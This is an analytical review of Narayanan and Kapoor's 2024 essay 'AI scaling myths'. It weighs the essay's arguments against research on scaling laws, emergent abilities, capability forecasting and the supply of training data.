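# "AI scaling myths": Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay and the evidence since

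## What the essay argued and what a scaling law measures

"AI scaling myths" is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how far language models can improve by growing larger. They published it on 27 June 2024 in their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which they have since renamed *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan was then a professor and director of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was finishing a doctorate, according to Princeton Engineering's interview *AI Snake Oil*.

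A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large sample of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) training takes. Model scaling means using more parameters, training data and compute. OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, released between 2019 and 2023, each used far more compute than its predecessor and could do things its predecessor could not. Many people concluded that the trend would hold for many more tenfold increases in scale and might end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the essay means AI that can do any economically valuable job as effectively as any human. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

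### The case for scaling

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed their readers to two statements of the opposing case. The more confident is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he had a financial stake in the forecast.

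In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude of "effective compute". The training compute of leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate, which has the same effect as adding compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the two together came to between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude, and in his rough comparison the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Projecting both trends to the end of 2027 gives about five more orders of magnitude, and he expected a similar jump in ability. He also counted "unhobbling", his word for methods that let a model use abilities it already has, such as step-by-step reasoning and tools. By 2027, he thought, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He warned that developers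 were running out of internet text and that progress would level off without some new method.

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Believer argues that models gain understanding by learning to predict text, since a model must grasp the gene-centred view of evolution to continue a passage of *The Selfish Gene*. The Believer adds that scores on standard tests had risen steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that the world could pay for ten thousand times GPT-4's scale with less than one percent of its GDP. The Skeptic answers that nobody wants next-word prediction for its own sake, that the tests reward memorised facts, and that scaling would need some 100,000 times more data than existed. Patel tentatively put the odds at 70 percent that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware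 advances" would reach AGI by 2040, and 30 percent that the Skeptic was right.

### Loss, perplexity and the Hoffmann formula

The scaling laws in this dispute concern a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A model reads text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity, which also falls as predictions improve, is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

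A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the laboratory DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, which they put at 1.69, is a floor: the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model could remove. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

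The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's results for that run and for one with ten times as many parameters and tokens. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the larger run needs a hundred times as much.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
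| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Perplexity | 6.9 | 6.1 |

A hundredfold increase over Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 6 percent, but halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 1.69, from 0.25 to 0.12. Patel thought it fairly clear that a model that reached the floor could automate most cognitive labour. By the formula, each further hundredfold increase halves the remaining gap again, so closing all but 3 percent of the original gap would take about ten billion times Chinchilla's compute.

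Both runs use about 20 tokens per parameter, which became the rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this ratio, but adds that it minimises loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

The constants are less certain than their decimal places imply. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed about 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding had distorted the data exponent and that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their floor is 1.82, and with their constants the loss in the same example falls even less, from 1.97 to 1.89. Even loss, the only thing a scaling law describes, is hard to extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports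 that, even with Epoch AI's improved fitting method, a formula fitted to small runs predicts the loss of much larger ones poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens.

*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how slowly such curves fall. In OpenAI's original scaling study of 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If accuracy is one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the power is anywhere near that high, and Ord describes the laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". His measure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because it treats the floor as error that a better model could remove. If accuracy is instead based on loss above the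 floor, the Hoffmann constants imply roughly a seventh power, which is still steep.

Ord also explains why the laws impressed people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei anyway. Spending had a lot of room to grow, and a model's value may rise much faster than its accuracy. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as the last, and the improvement was obvious.

A small fall in loss can accompany a visible change in ability because loss is an average over every token. If one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 5 percent to 95 percent, it has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.03. Slightly better guesses at common words could produce the same drop with no new ability. The results of Hoffmann and colleagues partly illustrate this. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind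 model trained with the same compute, by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, yet it did worse in college mathematics (32 percent against 37) and in formal logic. Those reversals may be noise, but even if they are, no one can tell from a single loss figure which subjects will improve.

### From premises to conclusions

Narayanan and Kapoor start from this gap between loss and ability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

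1. A scaling law describes only the fall in perplexity. Users care about emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones.
2. Scale has brought new abilities so far, but no known regularity governs their appearance.
3. Language models may be unable to do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data stops helping once every task it will ever contain is already there.
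4. Developers already use all the readily available text, and more will cost more and more.
5. Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes or rewrites, fills specific gaps and will not replace human text in bulk.
6. Cost now holds back adoption more than capability does, so the market favours smaller models, although training compute will probably keep rising.
7. Exponential trends end, sometimes abruptly, and the trendline does not show when.

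The points about perplexity and emergence are enough for the modest conclusion that past scaling does not guarantee future abilities. Aschenbrenner had disputed this before the essay appeared, in a footnote calling it a misconception that scaling holds only for perplexity. He argues that test scores also rise smoothly with compute once someone finds the right graph. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that a smooth measure would make emergence predictable. But they think such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills, a disagreement that experiments can test.

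The claim that there is "virtually no chance" is much stronger than the claim that there is no guarantee, and it does not follow from it. It has to rest on the obstacles to scaling, and Narayanan and Kapoor hedge those. They call the evidence on extrapolation incomplete and only lean toward the sceptical view of it, and they allow that a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling may remain. Their confidence could still be justified if scaling had to overcome every obstacle. With three independent obstacles and a one-in-three chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all three is about 4 percent. But these obstacles depend on one another. If larger models kept gaining valuable abilities, developers could afford more expensive data and would have a reason to build bigger models despite the price. Narayanan and Kapoor give no odds for any single obstacle, so a reader cannot reconstruct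 how they reached "virtually no chance".

Much also depends on what "alone" means. Read narrowly, it means more parameters, text and compute, the three axes Narayanan and Kapoor name, with the same training on next-token prediction. On this reading, the opponents they name hardly disagree with them. Aschenbrenner expected a plateau without new methods, and Patel thought the models were in deep trouble if synthetic data and self-play failed.

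In the broad sense, scaling includes anything a larger budget can buy, such as better algorithms, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (training a model on its own attempts at problems that a program can grade) and inference scaling (spending more computation on each answer). This sense is closer to the forecast Patel gave a 70 percent chance, and to Aschenbrenner's total when it includes unhobbling. The essay only partly addresses the broad forecast, because a shortage of human text does not directly limit a method that generates its own training data. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one such method, self-play, in which a system learns by playing games against itself. They grant that it worked in Go and may work for writing code, but they expect such domains to be exceptions.

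### Clock speeds and aircraft

Narayanan and Kapoor use two analogies to support the claim that trends can stop without notice. Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, levelled off in the 2000s. In their telling, manufacturers found further increases too costly and mostly pointless, because the processor was no longer the bottleneck. Aircraft speeds levelled off in the 1970s because the market came to value fuel efficiency. They infer that the end of scaling is "ultimately a business decision" and hard to foresee.

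A reader commented under the essay that chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds because Dennard scaling had ended, not simply because they chose to. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) largely supports this. Robert Dennard and colleagues showed in 1974 that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, it switches faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. Each generation of chips could therefore run at a higher clock speed without running hotter. But lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on increases the current that leaks through it when it is off, by a factor of about ten for every 100 millivolts. By the early 2000s this leakage had begun to matter, and voltage reductions slowed dramatically. Designers had meanwhile raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved, and chips were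 approaching 130 watts, the limit for air cooling.

Cost still played a part in the stall in clock speeds. Physical limits made higher speeds expensive, and manufacturers chose not to pay for them. Chilling a chip below room temperature was possible but too expensive for a home or office machine, and shortening the clock cycle further brought little extra performance. The aircraft case looks similar, since drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and increases fuel costs. Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason, that faster processors had become pointless, has less support. The National Research Council treated the slowdown in single-processor performance, after 16 years of growth above 50 percent a year, as a serious problem for the American economy.

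Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the clock-speed trendline itself. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap, as Kahng (2002) presented it, projected clock speeds of 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. By 2007 the roadmap started from 4.7 gigahertz and projected a rise of at most a quarter per chip generation. But people who studied the mechanism behind the trend had expected problems. The National Research Council cites a 2000 conference paper subtitled "The end of the road for conventional microarchitectures", and a 2002 article in an IBM journal discusses what to do when scaling "bogs down".

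So the analogy supports a warning against extending a curve without knowing what produces it, but not the idea that nobody can see a halt coming. Predicting a halt for language models in the same way would require a mechanism as definite as leakage current, and the nearest candidate in the essay is the supply of text. Later events also complicate the lesson, because manufacturers put several processors on each chip and performance kept rising for software that could divide its work among them. Two stalled trends also don't show how often trends stall. Patel's Believer has a counterexample in Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers kept going past one supposedly final obstacle after another.

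### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument is historical. They picture computing as a ladder on which each rung makes it easier to get a computer to do a new task. In their book, the ladder starts with special-purpose hardware and rises through programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models and finally instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. An unknown number of rungs lie between instruction-tuned models and AGI. At every rung, they write, researchers have been "terrible at predicting" how far the current approach would go and what would replace it. They also note that company heads spoke more cautiously about AGI in 2024, which they consider consistent with scaling running out.

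Readers of the essay answered that the errors go both ways, and that in the deep-learning era experts had mostly underestimated progress. Aschenbrenner gives the well-documented example of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems released in 2021, when the best models solved about 5 percent of them. According to the paper that introduced MATH, increasing budgets and parameter counts would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning if trends continued. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual score, about 50 percent, was far above the top of their range, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 90 percent. This is better evidence of underestimated progress than of scaling in the narrow sense, because the 50 percent score came from taking a majority vote among 64 attempts at each problem.

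The record of bad forecasts also counts against the essay's own headline claim. If nobody can tell from a given rung how far it leads, the reasonable response is wide uncertainty, but "virtually no chance" is a narrow forecast. The ladder does support a weaker claim, since none of the six earlier rungs was the last. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for estimating odds from such a run, would give the seventh about one chance in eight of being the last.

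## Scaling experiments: can new abilities be predicted?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that emergence "is not governed by any law-like behavior". In a footnote on smooth measures of ability, they called it "anyone's guess" which abilities the next tenfold increase would bring. Researchers can test this by training a series of models and forecasting the largest models' scores from those of the smaller ones. Most successful attempts came after the essay.

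### The dispute up to June 2024

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Scores stay near chance as training compute increases, then climb steeply past some threshold. In a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For Google's LaMDA models, the threshold was about 10²³. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had no major change of architecture but at least five times the compute, then beat chance, a result that extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted.

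*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance of a fully correct answer |
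|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score rises from almost zero to well over half. The weakest model would get zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it would seem unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the jumps claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. Both rules are common, so part of that figure may only reflect how often test designers use them. In a cleaner check, they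 took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and scored them again by the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a near miss like 37 is of little use. Some jumps also appear under other measures. When models transcribe words from the phonetic alphabet, even their loss on the correct answer has a sharp kink. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very important if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In 2022 his team had found that loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores had not yet risen, but this did not let them predict at what scale the scores would jump.

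A month before the essay, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) released some evidence of that kind in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which used about 100 public models rather than training new ones. They reduced each model's results on standard tests to a few numbers, the first of which accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. Within each family of models, the first number rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Scores on harder tasks were an S-shaped function of these numbers, and several supposedly emergent abilities could be predicted from models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The team also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps. But that prediction also used GPT-4's own results on simpler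 tests, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed.

The footnote therefore described the field fairly as of mid-2024. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which appeared the same month, likewise contrasts well-established laws for loss with a "less conclusive" literature on specific abilities. The flat statement that no law governs emergence overstated the evidence.

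### Jumps inside a single model

If an ability jumps even on a continuous measure, scoring cannot fully explain the jump. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps in Pythia, a series of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten training runs, each with different random starting values, for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model assigned to the right next number stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

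The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. The relevant heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens needed to copy the sequence. When the team inserted the later attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the leap, most of the ability appeared immediately.

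This supports Wei on sharpness, at least for simple skills in small models. Some of the smallest models learned the task and others of the same size never did, so a forecaster could at best give the probability that a particular run would succeed. That probability rises with size, and at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten runs succeeded. Even if a model learns each skill abruptly, its average score can climb gradually on a test that draws on hundreds of skills learned at different points.

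### How many tests follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give the best-known evidence for the essay's side in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They checked whether scores on 46 tests from an earlier study followed a simple curve, y = a·exp(cx) + b, where x is a measure based on the models' loss and y is the score. Only 18 tests, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. Of the rest, nine had no trend, seven were too noisy, six went up and down, and four got worse as loss fell. Only two showed the sudden breakthrough that the word "emergence" suggests, which made it the rarest reason for a forecast to fail among these tests.

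Small differences in method also changed the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss.

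The 39 percent figure is uncertain because the team sorted the curves by eye. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, pointed out that they had set no numerical threshold for a close fit. He had OpenAI's o3 model relabel the same 46 charts under several readings of the definition. The strictest reading left 3 predictable tests, and the others left between 23 and 30. Two runs of the same prompt gave 24 and 30. Every run labelled the 13 tests with no trend or a falling one as unpredictable, so more than a quarter of the collection is unpredictable under all of these readings.

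Researchers may miss some scaling trends because they tune their small models too little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to recover the scaling law for loss. They found no law when they tried 4 settings per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, and few researchers try so many. The experiment measured loss, but forecasts of test scores have the same problem. Even with well-tuned models, small errors grew when the team extrapolated.

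### Forecasting models left out of the fit

A curve may look smooth and still forecast badly, though even an irregular curve may be usable over a short range. The stronger studies therefore fit a formula to the scores of small models and compare its forecast with a larger model's actual score.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve tests. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that

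$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that random guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.2 and a model scored 20 percent, models with ten, a hundred and a thousand times its compute would score 36, 53 and 67 percent. A model with a hundredth of its compute would score about 2 percent. A single formula with no break in it can therefore produce the flat start and steep climb of an emergent ability.

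The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. They predicted the score directly, without the smooth substitute that Narayanan and Kapoor thought necessary in a footnote to their essay, and did better than methods that first predict a substitute. But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it forecasts how an ability will grow once it has appeared and leaves open the harder question of when it will appear.

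In 2023, a year before the essay, OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, according to Krajewski and colleagues. However, results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts reach. They used eight sizes of Pythia, covering five orders of magnitude of compute, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and the MATH competition set. They repeatedly fitted a formula to the models trained with less compute and tried to predict the performance of the one trained with the most. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, roughly the step from one GPT generation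 to the next.

They also tried a smooth measure of the kind the footnote refers to, the probability a model assigns to a worked solution. The constants linking this probability to the score held steady over about five orders of magnitude, but forecasts based on it were only about as accurate as those based on compute.

Loss on general text is a poor predictor of test results when models differ in their training data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared that ranking with the models' results on six hard tests. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then had each model read expert solutions and recorded, for each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A combination of these measures,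 chosen using other tests and only some of the models, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the test results. In a separate experiment, such measures roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later scores from early in its training, across an 18-fold range of compute.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that perplexity is more or less irrelevant to users is therefore more accurate for comparisons between model families than within one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, regardless of size or architecture. Even then, nobody may know in advance which abilities a model with a given loss will have.

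### Lifting small models off zero

None of this helps much when every affordable model scores zero. Any number of curves pass through a row of zeros, and they disagree wildly about what comes next. At Stanford, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round this by making the test easier in measured steps. The method works as follows:

1. Take a test with a worked solution to each problem, and let H be the amount of help. At H = 0 the model sees only the problem.
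2. Reveal part of the solution. In one version the model sees the first H fraction of it, with the final answer removed. In another it sees the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out, fewer as H rises.
3. Score every small model at many levels of H. Models that all score near zero without help now get different scores.
4. Fit one formula to all these scores, then set H to zero and compute to that of the large model. The result is the forecast.

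Apart from an adjustable floor and ceiling, the formula is

$$\text{accuracy}=\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)$$

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, the βs are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because C and H are simply added together, help has an exchange rate with compute: raising H by one unit has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 to the power β₂/β₁. A small model with a hint can therefore stand in for a larger model without one. That is an assumption, but the measurements roughly bear it out. In the Delphi series of open models, scores on GSM8K stayed close to zero up to 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent.

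The weakest models made little use of written hints, so for the longest forecasts the team used a third kind of hint. At each token, they added the predictions of a stronger model that was given the solution to those of the small model, with H as the weight. Using only models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 percent. The forecast from an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

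Across Delphi and four families of released models, on GSM8K and two much harder tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The error fell most where the ordinary method had almost no useful data. For one family, a curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest models predicted that a larger model would score near 100 percent on competition mathematics, but it scored 12 percent. With written hints, the forecast was off by 3 points.

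This is the best evidence against the claim that emergence follows no law, because the small models scored near zero. But the evidence is narrow. Delphi was the only one of the five families built as a scaling series on a single data recipe, and its largest model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The forecasts also needed several training runs at each size. With one run per size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that it is a matter of chance when a small model acquires a skill.

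### Abilities without a test

All these forecasts require an existing test, and the most far-reaching ones also require worked solutions. Researchers can now forecast scores on such tests in many cases, including some where small models fail completely. They have no comparable method for predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues described this problem in 2022, noting that nobody knows the full range of what a language model can do because nobody lists the tasks it will learn.

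*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), dated three days before the essay, separates two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of compute. An experiment could refute it by finding that loss had stopped falling. The strong hypothesis is that unexpected new abilities appear as loss falls. No result can refute it, because it specifies neither the ability nor the scale. If a larger model gains no new abilities, a believer can still expect them from an even larger one.

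Past surprises support the strong hypothesis less than they seem to, because it would have been consistent with any surprise. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register predictions before running an experiment. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in advance so that they could be compared with future models. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked their forecasts against models that already existed, which is a weaker test even though they left those models out of the fit.

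Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that test scores measure abilities. Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no such pattern in language models. Ruan and colleagues found that one number accounted for most of the variation across their tests, which is evidence against that claim. But the number could reflect either general ability or familiarity with the kind of text that tests contain, and a correlation between scores doesn't show which.

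Some abilities that would otherwise be unforeseen could be predicted if someone wrote a test for them in advance. Such tests are easiest to write for short problems with a known answer, and much harder for the jobs in the essay's definition of AGI, where a worked solution might take someone weeks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving a model the first part of a successful attempt at a long task and letting it finish, but they have not yet tried this.

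## Estimates and experiments on training data, human and synthetic

Forecasts of what larger models could do assume that developers can find enough text to train them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this, and argued that even YouTube, an obvious source, held much less usable speech than people supposed.

### How much text is left

Narayanan and Kapoor's YouTube estimate can be reworked from the site's roughly 150 billion minutes of video. People speak about 150 words a minute, so if every minute were speech, transcripts would come to 22.5 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens. Meta's open model Llama 3 had used 15 trillion. YouTube would provide less than that if under half of its minutes contained usable speech, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought most contained music, still images, game footage and the like, though they gave no exact share. If a tenth were usable, 3 trillion tokens would remain,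 and removing duplicates and poor-quality text, which they expected to cut the total by another factor of ten, would leave 0.3 trillion. Their conclusion holds even if every minute is usable speech, because adding 30 trillion tokens would only triple Llama 3's dataset, and they were arguing against people who expected ten or a hundred times more data.

The written web is a much larger reserve. Three weeks before the essay, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The figure covers only text good enough for training and includes the benefit of training on the same text several times, which they estimated was equivalent to having two to five times as much text. Without repetition, the stock would be about 60 to 150 trillion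 tokens, so Llama 3 had used between a tenth and a quarter of it.

The team expected developers to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it would last until 2028, when they expected training runs to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At five times the usual ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained at ten times the usual ratio.

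In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text a few times did little harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on how it is filtered and reused.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, counts images and video as well as text. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, and that text, images and video together come to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion. It puts all the video on the internet at 10 trillion seconds, or about 167 billion minutes, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for YouTube. But it counts 22 tokens for each second of visual content, whereas speech yields about three. Nobody knows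 how much a model would learn about language from video footage, and Epoch AI notes that there is little research on the question.

A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. It said that finding data for them might be challenging, but that synthetic and multimodal data should be enough. None of the scaling studies from April to November 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page revises the estimate of the data stock.

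Developers found more data after the essay. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in April 2025, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, though these totals include some synthetic text and images. Both are more than twice the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 a year earlier, so companies were able to collect more than that. Training data still grew more slowly than training compute, which rises about fourfold a year.

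### Repetition, filtering and price

If the supply of text stops growing, developers can still enlarge their models. In the Hoffmann formula, training on 300 trillion tokens leaves a data penalty of 0.036 that adding parameters cannot remove. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training larger models on a fixed stock of text could bring as much progress as up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before levelling off.

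Developers can also train on the same text more times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model improved over the first passes, then got worse as it memorised the text. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

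The team increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helped too. They extrapolated the loss that both methods would reach with unlimited compute, and estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 percent of the gain from averaging.

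Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text as this experiment used, and only an extrapolation suggests that the gain would persist at larger scale. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens also can't simply be multiplied by five, because it already includes a benefit from repetition.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted that researchers had turned from collecting more text to cleaning what they had. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates how much this has helped. The experiment trained small models with combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Large models may benefit less from better data, because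 they have more room to absorb poor text. Most of the datasets were also filtered from the same web crawl, and filtering cannot add new text.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI had used up all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world had reached "peak data". *Are LLMs running out of data?*, a December 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answers Sutskever and others with "Supply is elastic!", meaning that people will provide more data if developers pay more.

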